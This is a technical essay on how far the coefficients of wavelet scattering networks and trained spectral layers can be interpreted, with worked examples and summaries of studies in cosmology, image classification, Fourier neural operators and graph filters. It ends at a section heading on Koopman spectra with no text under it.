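The designer of a scattering network chooses its wavelets in advance, so the network doesn't have to learn a basis. But it takes absolute values between rounds of filtering, so its coefficients, unlike Fourier coefficients, are not amplitudes in an expansion. To interpret a coefficient, we need to know what the combination of wavelet filtering, absolute values and averaging measures.

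### Two rounds of filtering

*Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) uses scattering to classify images, such as handwritten digits, that may be shifted or slightly stretched. The magnitudes of an image's Fourier coefficients stay the same when the image shifts, but they can change a lot when it is stretched slightly. Stretching a signal by 1% turns a wave with 10 cycles into one with 9.9, which is almost the same. But it turns a wave with 1,000 cycles into one with about 990, which moves its energy to a different coefficient. The magnitudes also discard too much information. For example, a click and a chirp, which is a tone of steadily rising frequency, can have identical magnitudes.

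A wavelet covers a band of frequencies, so a slightly stretched wave usually stays within the same band. When the image shifts, the wavelet's output shifts too, and averaging the output removes this dependence on position. But a wavelet's values add up to zero, so the average of its output over a whole image is always zero. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this. Bruna and Mallat explain that the absolute value is essentially the only operation that preserves a signal's length, never moves two signals further apart, and gives the same result whether it is applied before or after a deformation.

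Let ψ be a wavelet, with λ denoting its scale and orientation, and let φ be a smooth averaging window about 2ᴶ pixels wide. If ∗ denotes convolution, the coefficients of the first three orders are

S₀ = x ∗ φ

S₁(λ₁) = |x ∗ ψ_λ₁| ∗ φ

S₂(λ₁, λ₂) = ||x ∗ ψ_λ₁| ∗ ψ_λ₂| ∗ φ

The order 0 coefficients are a blurred copy of the image. Each order 1 coefficient measures the average strength, within a local window, of detail of one size and direction. The averaging removes any variation in that strength within the window. Order 2 recovers some of this variation by applying a second wavelet to the strengths before averaging.

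Further rounds are possible but add little. Bruna and Mallat measured the energy, or squared length, of the coefficients for a set of ordinary photographs after subtracting each photograph's average brightness. With the widest window, the order-1 coefficients contained 73% of the energy, order 2 contained 22% and order 3 less than 4%.

Cotter and Kingsbury (2017), in *Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks*, count the channels for a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, using four scales and six orientations:

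| Order | What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three colours | 3 |
| 1 | 4 scales × 6 orientations | 24 |
| 2 | 6 pairs of scales × 36 pairs of orientations | 216 |
| Total | | 243 |

Orders 1 and 2 use a greyscale version of the image. There are only six pairs of scales because the second wavelet must be coarser than the first. The strength of a fine pattern mostly varies over distances larger than the pattern, so the other pairs would contain little energy. Each channel has a value at 16 positions, which makes 3,888 numbers, compared with 12,288 in the original image.

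### A steady tone and a burst

A small example shows what the second round adds. It uses simple differences in place of the smooth, complex-valued wavelets of a real scattering network. Consider two signals:

steady = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)

burst = (2, −2, 2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The fine wavelet takes half the difference between each sample and the next, with wraparound. The coarse wavelet subtracts the mean of the next four values from the mean of the current four. The averages cover the whole signal.

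| | Steady | Burst |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0: average of the signal | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute output of the fine wavelet | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Order 1: average of the row above | 1 | 1 |
| Order 2: average absolute output of the coarse wavelet, applied to the fine wavelet's row | 0 | 1 |

Both signals have the same average amount of fine detail, so the first-order coefficients can't distinguish them. The second-order coefficients differ because the detail in the burst is concentrated in one half of the signal.

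Delaying the burst in the example doesn't change any of the coefficients, so they contain no information about when it happened. Reversing the sign of every sample doesn't change the first- and second-order coefficients, so at these orders a white line on black has the same coefficients as a black line on white. Doubling the burst's amplitude doubles the coefficients at both orders. A large second-order coefficient can therefore come from a strong signal rather than a concentrated one, and dividing it by the first-order coefficient is often more informative.

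### What the guarantees cover

Scattering networks have two well-known mathematical guarantees. The first is that they are non-expansive:

‖S(x) − S(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

Adding noise to an image therefore can't change its coefficients by more than the size of the noise. The second guarantee limits the effect of a small, smooth deformation. If τ is the distance that the deformation moves each point, and ∇τ measures how much it stretches the image locally, then

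‖S(deformed x) − S(x)‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ (2⁻ᴶ max|τ| + max|∇τ|)

where C is a constant and m is the highest order in the network. Shifting the whole image involves no stretching, so its effect is small if the shift is much smaller than the averaging window.

*Analysis of Time-Frequency Scattering Transforms* (Czaja and Li, 2016) examines when such results hold. With unlimited layers, the known bound is useful only if a certain sum over all the layers is finite, and the proofs that it is finite require extra assumptions about the wavelets and the signal. With a fixed number of layers, the assumptions about the signal are unnecessary, but the bound weakens as layers are added.

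These guarantees are useful for classification, but they don't determine what a coefficient means. A network that outputs zero for every image satisfies both. So does a scattering network after a rotation that turns each of its 243 channels into a mixture of all the original ones. Rotation preserves distances, so both inequalities hold exactly as before, but no channel now corresponds to a particular scale and orientation. The original channels are easier to read because of how they are constructed, which the guarantees don't cover. The guarantees also apply only to the features, so a classifier with large weights can still turn a small change in the coefficients into a large change in its score.

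### What each order measures

A power spectrum gives the energy of a signal at each frequency. First-order coefficients resemble a coarse power spectrum, because each one approximates the energy in a wavelet's frequency band. They are only approximate because the network averages absolute values rather than squares.

This difference makes the coefficients sensitive to sparsity. If two images have equal energy in a band, the one with its energy concentrated in a few places has a smaller average absolute value. Bruna and Mallat show that, for suitable wavelets, the energy in the band equals the total energy of the first-order coefficient and the higher-order coefficients derived from it. The sparser image therefore has less energy in order 1 and more in the higher orders. The second wavelet's scale shows how far apart the strong and weak regions are.

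Bruna and Mallat demonstrate this with two textures that have the same power spectrum. One is a photograph, and the other is Gaussian noise, which is fully determined by its mean and power spectrum. They measured the squared distance between the photograph's coefficients and the average coefficients of the noise, then divided it by the typical squared distance of a noise sample from that average. The ratio was 1 for first-order coefficients, meaning the photograph was no further from the average than a typical noise sample, and 5 for second-order coefficients.

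The practical benefit depends on the data. On CUReT, a set of photographs of 61 materials, a classifier made errors on 1% of images with the Fourier spectrum, 0.5% with first-order scattering coefficients, and 0.2% with both first- and second-order coefficients. The second order helped, but the materials were already easy to distinguish without it.

Second-order coefficients can also reveal faults in simulations. *Multiscale Turbulence Synthesis* (Lesaffre, Durrive and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to imitate turbulent flows with little computation. For a limited time, the imitations matched full simulations in their power spectra and in the statistics of differences between points, but their scattering statistics differed more.

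### Maps of matter in the universe

Cosmology offers one of the best examples of interpretable scattering coefficients. Matter bends light from distant galaxies, and astronomers use the resulting distortions to map the matter. In *A new approach to observational cosmology using the scattering transform*, Cheng, Ting and colleagues (2020) used simulated maps to estimate how much matter the universe contains and how strongly that matter clumps together. The power spectrum mainly determines one combination of these two properties, so more matter with weaker clumping can produce almost the same spectrum as less matter with stronger clumping.

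The maps have no preferred direction, so Cheng and colleagues averaged the coefficients over all orientations. With eight scales, this left 1 coefficient of order 0, 8 of order 1 and 28 of order 2. The table shows how precisely different methods could determine the two properties from one map. A higher score means a smaller area of uncertainty.

| Method | Score with realistic noise | Score without noise |
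|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 40 | 104 |
| Scattering, orders 1 and 2 | 91 | 446 |
| Scattering, orders 0, 1 and 2 | 140 | 1,053 |
| Convolutional neural network | 121 | 1,201 |

The network's scores were calculated differently from the scattering scores, so small differences between them don't mean much. On this task, 37 coefficients with known formulas performed about as well as a trained network.

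Cheng and colleagues describe the second order as the "clustering of clustering". The first wavelet picks out structures of one size, and the second measures how those structures group together at a larger scale. To test this description, they varied the two properties of the simulated universe together. Changes that barely affected the power spectrum substantially altered the ratios of second-order to first-order coefficients, while changes that did affect the spectrum altered the first-order coefficients but hardly affected the ratios. In noisy maps, the information in the first-order coefficients overlapped more with the information in the ratios.

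This is good evidence that the description is correct, though the setting is unusually favourable. There are only 37 coefficients, the maps have the same statistics everywhere, and physicists already think about matter in terms of clustering at different scales.

A scattering coefficient can measure how matter clusters, but it doesn't reveal what caused the clustering. *Impact of baryonic feedback on HSC Y1 weak lensing non-Gaussian statistics* (Grandón, Marques and colleagues, 2024) examines scattering coefficients and several other statistics in a survey by the Subaru telescope. Black holes and stars push gas around, which changes how matter clusters at small scales. In simulated observations, ignoring this effect could bias an estimate of clumping by up to one standard deviation. In the real data, including the smallest scales changed the estimates by no more than half a standard deviation.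 Grandón and colleagues conclude that either the effect of the gas is small in this survey or some other error cancels it.

### Looking at what the coefficients respond to

Ordinary photographs are harder to describe in terms of clustering, so Cotter and Kingsbury tried to see what each channel responds to by adapting a method for visualizing trained networks. For each channel, they found the nine images in a large collection that produced the strongest responses. They then set all but one coefficient to zero and ran the network backwards to produce a picture.

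The first-order pictures showed edges, much like those from the first layer of a trained image-recognition network. Some second-order channels also responded to edges, including rippled edges, especially when both wavelets had the same orientation. When the orientations were very different, the pictures looked like checkerboards. Pictures from the second layer of VGG, a trained convolutional network, included corners, crosses and curves.

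Cotter and Kingsbury suggest that this difference may explain why scattering networks were less accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A scattering network with a trained classifier reached about 83%, compared with 93% for a trained deep network. The explanation is plausible, but the pictures alone aren't enough to confirm it. Cotter and Kingsbury also designed new filters that respond to corners and curves, but left testing them in a classifier to a later paper.

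The pictures also contain information that the coefficients don't. Taking absolute values discards the phase of each wavelet's output, which gives the positions of the peaks and troughs. Cotter and Kingsbury ran the network backwards using phases saved from the original image. Each picture therefore shows the part of one image that caused a strong response, and images with quite different patterns could produce the same response.

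Czaja and Li likewise write that it is "hard to precisely describe what information the second-order terms capture". They compared a wavelet scattering network with one whose filters cover frequency bands of equal width, using a portrait of a woman in a feathered hat. The first-order coefficients of the equal-width network picked out individual features, such as parts of the hat and face. Its strongest second-order coefficients mainly showed the ripples of the feather, whereas those of the wavelet network showed more of the hair and round shapes.

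They attribute part of the difficulty to the absolute value, because Fourier analysis, the standard tool for understanding convolutions, isn't well suited to nonlinear operations. The usual description of second-order coefficients as interactions between scales is a heuristic argument. It is accurate but limited, since a person can't tell from it whether to expect a feather or a head of hair. The comparison also shows that the choice of filters affects what appears in the second order, just as the choice of basis affects linear coefficients.

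### Changing the coefficients

A stronger test of an interpretation is to change some coefficients and see how the image changes. Cheng, Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Scattering Spectra Models for Physics*, did this with an extended set of statistics called scattering spectra, which include the average absolute value and average square of each wavelet's output, as well as correlations between outputs at different scales. To generate an image with given statistics, a computer usually starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the statistics match.

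The researchers used this method to imitate five kinds of physical field, including dark matter and turbulence. The full set had 11,705 coefficients for each field of 256 × 256 pixels, but reduced sets of 204 to 615 produced images that looked just as realistic. The imitations also matched most standard statistics of the originals.

They then changed the coefficients of a dark matter map in groups. Multiplying all the correlations by 3 or by ⅓ changed how sparse the structures were. Changing how much the correlations depended on the wavelets' orientations made the structures look more like points or more like curves. These results link large groups of coefficients to visible features, though the researchers judged the changes by eye and the experiment doesn't show what any single coefficient does.

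Researchers can also combine coefficients to test a field for a specific property. Some combinations should be zero if the field has the same statistics in every direction. An index based on them was 0 for the three fields with no preferred direction, 0.32 for turbulence in a magnetic field and 0.28 for turbulence that the researchers had squeezed. A physicist could use this index without understanding each coefficient in it.

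The method fails on some images. It couldn't reproduce a standard model from statistical physics at its critical temperature. When it used the full set of coefficients from a single sparse image, it had the opposite problem and copied the image almost exactly, apart from a shift. Those coefficients contained nearly all the information in the image.

### The trained classifier

The features of a standard scattering network are fixed, but a classifier trained on them produces the final prediction. A linear classifier with ten classes would have 38,880 weights for the 3,888 coefficients of Cotter and Kingsbury's 64 × 64 image.

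The weights a linear classifier gives to scattering coefficients are hard to interpret because the coefficients are correlated. Bruna and Mallat found strong correlations between coefficients of the same order, and for natural images a third of the cosine combinations of the coefficients contained more than 99% of the coefficients' energy. A coefficient with a large weight may therefore be a suppressor, which cancels unwanted variation in other coefficients. Bruna and Mallat also note that replacing all the coefficients with these cosine combinations does not affect a linear classifier's decisions, although it changes the weights, as any change of basis does.

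Their own classifiers were more complicated. Their best result with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits came from a support vector machine whose kernel has infinitely many features. Its error rate was 0.43%, compared with 0.53% for a trained convolutional network.

They also used a simpler classifier that calculates the average coefficients for each digit and the main directions in which examples of that digit vary. It ignores differences in those directions and chooses the digit with the nearest average. This rule is easy to state, but with 40,000 training images the classifier used 140 directions for each digit, and each direction can mix all the coefficients. Someone could understand the procedure and still not know why the classifier mistook a particular 4 for a 9.

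### Finding solar panels

*Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2024) uses a scattering network to investigate a problem in detecting solar panels. Electricity grid operators need to know how many buildings have panels, and deep networks can find them in aerial photographs. But a network trained on photographs from one provider may fail on photographs from another, even when they show the same roofs.

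Kasmi and colleagues used Google images to train a deep network and a linear classifier that takes scattering coefficients as input. They tested both models on other Google images and on images from IGN, the French national mapping agency. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that were correct with the share of panels that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Google images | IGN images |
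|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Scattering coefficients with a linear classifier | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Random guessing | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The scattering model did better than the deep network on the new images, but it was only slightly better than guessing on either set, so a grid operator couldn't rely on it to count panels.

Kasmi and colleagues chose the scattering network because they consider it interpretable by design. Each coefficient has a known scale, which on an aerial photograph corresponds to a distance on the ground. Details 1 to 2 pixels wide in the original Google images are 10 to 20 centimetres across. They report that the scattering model used information at a scale of two pixels. Its score hardly changed between image providers, and they concluded that clean features at this scale transfer well but aren't very good for identifying panels. They inferred that the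 deep network depends on coarser features, above 8 pixels, and on noise.

The steady score is weak evidence for this conclusion, since random guessing also scores the same on both sets. Other evidence, which doesn't depend on the scattering model, supports part of it. Across 4,321 pairs of images, the deep network's prediction tended to change more when their coarse details were less similar, with a correlation of −0.41.

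The scale of each scattering coefficient shows what information was available to the linear classifier, but not how much it used each part. One way to find out would be to remove the coefficients for one scale at a time, retrain the classifier and compare its scores on both sets of photographs.

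## Do spectral layers stay readable once they are trained and stacked?

In the solar panel experiment, training changed the classifier but not the wavelets, so each coefficient kept its known scale. Many newer spectral models also train their filters and stack several layers of them with nonlinear functions in between. After training, we have to work out what the filters do instead of looking it up. Stacking causes a separate problem, even if we know every filter exactly.

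### One wave in, several waves out

Filters never change a wave's frequency, but nonlinear functions create new frequencies. The simplest example is squaring a cosine:

cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ

The result is a constant, which has frequency zero, plus a wave at double the original frequency. Nothing is left at the original frequency. The same happens to the slow wave from the four-sample example, s = (1, 0, −1, 0). Its square is (1, 0, 1, 0), which is half the constant plus half the fast wave.

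In a model with two filters, the first might keep only the slow frequency. The model then squares the result, and the second filter keeps only the fast frequency.

| Frequency | First filter | Second filter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the squaring, the output would always be zero, as we would expect from the products. With it, the slow wave produces a fast wave of amplitude one half. Doubling the slow wave makes the output four times as large, so no fixed multiplier describes the model, even though we know both filters completely.

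Nonlinear functions also make waves interact. Squaring the signal 3s + 2f, where s is the slow wave and f is the fast wave, gives 8.5 of the constant, 12 of the slow wave and 4.5 of the fast wave. The 12 is twice the product of the original amplitudes, 2 × 3 × 2. It would be zero if either original wave were missing, so there is no natural way to divide it between them.

Deep networks more often use a function that replaces negative values with zero. Given a cosine of amplitude 1, this function produces a wave of amplitude 0.5 at the original frequency, a constant of 0.32, a wave of amplitude 0.21 at double the frequency, and weaker waves at four times the frequency and beyond. The next layer filters all of these, and the nonlinear function after it mixes them again.

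### Fourier neural operators

A Fourier neural operator is a deep network that learns to turn one function into another, for example to predict a fluid's future velocity from its present velocity. In the version that *From Spectral Methods to Sample Complexity Bounds for Fourier Neural Operators* (2026) analyses, a linear map first turns the input at each point into several hidden values, called channels. A series of Fourier layers then transforms the channels, and another linear map turns them into the output. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) gives the formula for one layer:

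v_new(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹[R F(v)](x) )

Here F is the Fourier transform, and R contains the learned multipliers for the frequencies the designer keeps. W is a learned matrix that mixes the channels the same way at every point, and σ is the nonlinear function.

For each frequency k, the multiplier R(k) is a matrix of complex numbers (*Predicting The Evolution of Interfaces with Fourier Neural Operators*, 2025), with 1,024 entries when there are 32 channels. Each entry determines how strongly wave k in one channel contributes to wave k in another, and how far the wave shifts. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) lists interpretability among the strengths of this step. The claim is reasonable for the step alone, which is the four-sample filter with more channels.

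Even within one layer, though, R is only part of the filter. W acts identically at every point, so it treats all frequencies alike. Before the nonlinear function, the layer therefore multiplies each kept frequency by W + R(k) and every other frequency by W. In a layer with one channel and W = 1, R(k) = 0 leaves a wave unchanged and R(k) = −1 removes it, so a reader who looked only at R would misread both. *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) points out that high frequencies outside the kept range can still pass through W and the nonlinear function.

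The sizes of the entries are also partly arbitrary. If we multiply one of the channels entering the first layer by 10 and divide every weight that uses it by 10, the network computes the same function. The same is true if we mix those channels with any invertible matrix and undo the mixture in the weights that use them, so the individual entries in that layer are not identifiable.

The multipliers are also harder to interpret because they usually depend on how many waves fit in the domain, not on the wavelength. Three waves fit on a one-metre strip if each is 33 centimetres long, and on a two-metre strip if each is 67 centimetres long, but the same multiplier applies to both. *Euclidean Fourier Neural Operators* (2026) notes that such weights need refitting for a new domain, and instead makes the multiplier a function of physical frequency. This should also make the multiplier easier to read,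 since a statement about 33-centimetre waves still makes sense on a longer strip. The paper also lists variants whose multipliers depend on position. Those layers are no longer filters in the usual sense, so a curve of multiplier against frequency can't describe them.

Even so, the multipliers don't describe the whole network. In the third layer, they apply to waves in that layer's input, which earlier nonlinear functions have partly created. The output responds linearly to a tiny change in one particular input, but a change at one frequency still spreads to others because σ usually has a different slope at different points. This linear description also holds only near that input.

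The grid can matter too. In the four-sample example, squaring the fast wave gives (1, 1, 1, 1), a constant. By the formula for a squared cosine, the result should also contain a wave with four cycles, but that wave has the same value at all four samples and looks like a constant, whereas eight samples would reveal it. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* says that the behaviour of standard Fourier neural operators depends on the grid's resolution and the frequencies kept, and this confusion between frequencies is one way that can happen.

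### Filters on graphs

Some data lie on a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, such as people in a social network. Graphs have no sinusoids, so spectral graph filters use the eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which compares each node with its neighbours. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue varies little between linked nodes, so the eigenvalues serve as frequencies. Training sets a curve g, and the filter multiplies the data's component along each eigenvector by g(λ), where λ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

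For three nodes in a chain, the curve g(λ) = 1 − λ/3 gives this filter:

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1) | ⅔ |
| 3 | (1, −2, 1) | 0 |

This filter is easy to read. It smooths the data, replacing the middle value with the average of all three. But this three-node graph doesn't determine the whole curve g. Adding λ(λ − 1)(λ − 3) to g changes nothing at the graph's eigenvalues, 0, 1 and 3, so the filter stays the same, but g(2) changes from ⅓ to −5/3. A chain of four nodes has an eigenvalue of 2, so the two curves would act very differently on that chain. Someone who plots a learned curve should trust it only at or near eigenvalues that occurred in the training graphs.

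Stacked layers are also harder to read on graphs than on a time line. Squaring (1, 0, −1) gives (1, 0, 1), which is two thirds of the constant plus a third of the last eigenvector. There is no general rule like frequency doubling to predict this mix, because it depends on the shape of the graph.

### Adding learned layers to a scattering network

Scattering networks allow a more gradual test, since researchers can keep the wavelets fixed and add a little learning at a time. Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017), in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, placed learned layers on top of fixed scattering coefficients. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, replaced most of those layers with a single learned dictionary. Both groups measured accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the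 percentage of photographs whose correct category was among the model's five best guesses. The scores are outdated as measures of image recognition, but they show what each addition contributed.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scattering with a trained classifier | 65.3% |
| Scattering, three learned layers, classifier | 79.6% |
| Scattering, learned dictionary, classifier | 81.0% |
| The same, with a second matrix left free | 83.7% |
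| Scattering followed by a 10-layer deep network | 88.6% |
| An ordinary 18-layer deep network | 88.8% |

The fixed wavelets could replace the early layers of a deep network with almost no loss of accuracy, but most of the later layers still had to be trained.

Oyallon and colleagues could partly read the first of their three learned layers because each scattering coefficient that enters it has a known orientation. They took the Fourier transform of the layer's weights across orientations and found most of the energy at low frequencies. The weights therefore changed slowly from one angle to the next, so rotating a small patch of the image slightly would have little effect. To check that this description captured what mattered, they set the smallest 80% of the transformed weights to zero without retraining, and accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points.

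This is good evidence because the test changes the network and measures the result. Repeating the test on the original weights would show how much of the sparsity comes from the Fourier basis. The method also depends on labels supplied by the scattering network. The outputs of the first learned layer have no orientation labels, and Oyallon and colleagues left the next two layers for future work.

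Zarka and colleagues wanted every step before the classifier to be a known mathematical operation. If β is the list of scattering features at one position and the columns of D are the dictionary's elements, their network looks for the non-negative coefficients α that minimise

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The sum is a sparsity penalty. The dictionary has 2,048 elements for 256 features, so it is not a basis, and β may have many expansions. With the penalty, only about 4% of the coefficients are nonzero. Twelve layers carry out the search, each improving the previous estimate:

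α_new = max(0, α + Dᵀ(β − Dα) − λₙ)

The threshold λₙ shrinks from layer to layer. A theorem guarantees rapid convergence if the dictionary elements are different enough, but the trained dictionary missed this condition by a factor of more than 100. Zarka and colleagues therefore measured the error directly and found that after twelve layers the mean squared error was only 2% of the size of the true solution.

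When training was allowed to replace Dᵀ with a separate matrix, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.7%, but the layers no longer solved the minimisation problem. The formula still looked like a sparse-coding algorithm, so a reader who knew only the architecture would have described the network wrongly.

Even the version that solves the problem is only partly explained. It represents each patch with a few dictionary elements, but we don't know what the elements stand for. Zarka and colleagues interpret them as features that distinguish between categories, and suggest analysing the dictionary in later research. In addition, the classifier that receives the code is an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units.

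### What stays the same when training is repeated

Networks trained from different random starting weights usually end up with different individual neurons. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, looked for something that such networks share, mainly studying networks with fixed wavelets and learned matrices that mix the channels.

In wide trained networks, Guth and colleagues found that the covariance of each layer's weights converged to the same values across training runs, apart from a rotation of the channels that they could calculate and undo. The covariance averages the products of pairs of weights over all the neurons in a layer, and different neurons can give the same covariance. Suppose one layer has two neurons with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and another has two neurons with weights (√2, 0) and (0, √2). No neuron in one layer matches a neuron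 in the other, but the layers have the same covariance because in both the average square of each weight is 1 and the average product of the two weights is 0.

They then tested whether the covariances were enough to rebuild a network. They took a trained network with seven hidden layers, discarded its neurons, and drew new random ones with the same covariances, rotating each layer to fit the one before it. These are the results for the widest networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

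| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 92% |
| New random neurons, original classifier rotated to fit | 85% |
| New random neurons, retrained classifier | 89% |

So most of what these networks had learned was in the covariances, and anyone studying the neurons one at a time would have seen mostly random numbers. The comparison is limited because Guth and colleagues cite a method with no learned features that reaches 90% on the same photographs, though they report that most such methods score below 83%.

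The covariances are nearly identifiable, but they are not legible. Their main eigenvectors are directions among hidden channels, and the method does not assign those directions a meaning. In the early layers, these eigenvectors nearly coincide with the directions in which the channels vary most, so they reflect the general statistics of photographs more than the differences between categories.

The result also fails on harder problems. On ImageNet, Guth and colleagues found that random neurons with the right covariances were an inadequate substitute for trained ones at the widths used in practice. They cite other research in which individual neurons of ImageNet networks respond to recognisable things. Whether to examine neurons or covariances therefore depends on the network's width and task, even when its wavelets are fixed.

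### Training that stays close to a known algorithm

In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) name the two kinds of explanation that Zarka and colleagues' network separates. A generic interpretation, such as the statement that a network performs sparse coding, applies to an architecture whatever its weights, while a specific interpretation explains what a particular set of weights computes. Ordinary training can leave a network with a generic interpretation but no specific one, which Zhang and colleagues call the algorithmic alignment gap.

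Their remedy is to start with weights that have a specific interpretation and limit how much training can change them. They apply it to photographs of textures such as cloth or gravel. They treat each photograph as one sample from a random process with the same statistics everywhere, so averages over the photograph, such as scattering coefficients, estimate those statistics.

The network starts as an exact scattering transform, built from small filters that training can change. The weights that would mix channels start at zero. Zhang and colleagues first train only a linear classifier on top, then train everything with a penalty on the distance between the filters and their starting values.

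They also prove a bound on the gap between a network's error on its training images and its error on new ones. Under a stability condition, the bound grows in proportion to R/√M, where R is the greatest distance the weights can move and M is the number of training images. This is a reason to expect good results from small datasets, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone can understand the network.

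The four datasets were DTD (47 kinds of texture), EuroSAT (satellite images), MinC-2500 (photographs of materials) and SuroTex (textures from everyday surroundings). The table gives percent accuracy after training on all the training data. ScatNet B.A. is a competing model that keeps its wavelets fixed and learns how to combine channels.

| Dataset | Fixed scattering | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Fine-tuned, strong penalty | Same network, random start | ScatNet B.A. |
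|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 35.4 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 34.1 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT | 87.1 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| MinC-2500 | 40.6 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 55.4 | 69.6 |
| SuroTex | 94.6 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 98.8 | 99.5 |

Starting from scattering helped most when data were scarce. With eight or nine images per class on EuroSAT, the fine-tuned network reached 64.8%, compared with 45.4% from a random start and 43.9% for ScatNet B.A. With the smallest training sets, it had the best average on all four datasets, though its lead on MinC-2500 was within the variation between runs.

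ScatNet B.A. won clearly on MinC-2500, leading from 1% of the training data upwards. Zhang and colleagues consider this the least texture-like of the datasets, so the assumptions behind the starting weights fit it worst. ScatNet B.A. was also slightly ahead on SuroTex from 5% upwards.

With all the data, the strong penalty reduced accuracy on every dataset, by 1 to 7 percentage points. On MinC-2500, the penalised network did worse than the same architecture trained freely from a random start.

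Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the trained filters were still wavelets, in three ways:

- A wavelet's values must add up to zero. The filters from a random start clearly failed this test. The typical fine-tuned filter came much closer to passing, and the penalty brought it closer still. The worst fine-tuned filters deteriorated as the training set grew, but the penalty limited this.
- For each filter, they found the most similar Morlet wavelet, the type they had started with. Fine-tuned filters were much closer to this family than filters from a random start that had moved equally far, so the similarity isn't only a result of having moved less.
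- They compared the orientation, frequency and bandwidth of each fitted wavelet with the original. With the strong penalty, these hardly changed. Without it, they changed considerably on every dataset except EuroSAT.

This is much better evidence than the usual claim that a model is interpretable because of its architecture, since it comes from measuring the trained weights and comparing them with weights that lack the property. The results also show a trade-off between accuracy and staying close to the algorithm used to explain the networks. Of the fine-tuned networks, the unpenalised ones were the most accurate and had moved furthest from that algorithm.

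A network's filters can all be well-formed wavelets and the network can still be hard to interpret. ScatNet B.A. never changes its wavelets and learns only how to combine channels. The fine-tuned network can also learn to mix channels, so one of its outputs may no longer measure a single pair of scales and orientations. Checking the shape of each filter doesn't rule this out. A stronger test would compare the trained network's outputs with the texture statistics they are supposed to estimate, or use the interpretation to predict which images the network will misclassify.

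### Replacing the network with integral equations

If a trained network can't be read, we can try to imitate it with a model that can. Arzani, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and generalizing deep learning in physics-based problems with functional linear models*, do this for networks that solve physics problems. When the input is a two-dimensional map f and the output is a single number u, their imitation, or surrogate, has the form

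u = Σ w g( ∫∫ ψ(x, y) T[f](x, y) dx dy )

Each term transforms the map with a simple function T, averages it with weights ψ, and may apply another simple function g. The researchers choose a library of 58 to 2,162 candidate terms, depending on the problem, and a regression finds the coefficients w. A term can have a clear meaning, such as the total stiffness of a material when f is its stiffness at each point.

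They trained the surrogates on the networks' predictions, then tested both the surrogates and the networks on inputs outside the training range. The table shows average absolute errors, in different units for each problem.

| Prediction | Network, training range | Surrogate, training range | Network, outside it | Surrogate, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in a stretched material | 4.57 | 7.54 | 23.98 | 12.53 |
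| Maximum speed of flow through a porous material | 0.0038 | 0.011 | 0.17 | 0.054 |
| Speed at each point in a porous material | 0.0019 | 0.0057 | 0.014 | 0.0073 |
| Detailed flow in a narrowed artery, from a rough simulation | 0.00058 | 0.0042 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| Friction on the artery wall | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.18 | 0.046 |

The surrogates were more accurate than the networks outside the training range on four of the five problems. That makes them useful predictors but counts against them as explanations of the networks. In the first problem, the network's average error was 23.98 and the surrogate's was 12.53, so their predictions must have differed by at least 11.45 on average. The surrogates are more trustworthy as explanations within the range where someone has compared them with the network. In a sixth problem, Arzani and colleagues queried a network over a narrow range of inputs, and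 the surrogate's predictions closely matched the network's.

The researchers base their claim of interpretability on defining an interpretable model as one that is additive, sparse and linear, and they leave interpreting the physics for future work. The surrogates are linear in their coefficients, but not always in the input, since some terms square the map or apply an exponential. They are not always sparse either. For the maximum flow speed, the sparse version performed poorly on the test data, so the researchers used a ridge penalty, which generally leaves all 128 terms in the equation. Many terms differ only in the width of the area they average over, so they can be almost interchangeable, and their coefficients may then be as unstable as those of the overlapping features in the glass simulation.

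### Learned spectral dictionaries

The captioning model by Kiruluta and Burity has all these difficulties because its atoms, which are waves across positions in a layer's hidden activations, are both trained and stacked. In a late layer, a slow atom describes slow variation in activations that many nonlinear blocks have already transformed. That variation need not correspond to anything that varies slowly in the photograph.

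Kiruluta and Burity's pictures of four atoms are weaker evidence than Oyallon and colleagues provided for one layer, or Zhang and colleagues for their filters. The same methods would work here. Someone could retrain the captioning model from different random weights and see whether an atom for surfboards and ski poles reappears. If it didn't, the atom could still matter in the original model, but its appearance would depend on chance in training as well as on the data.

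## What can be read from a Koopman spectrum, and when does it mislead?

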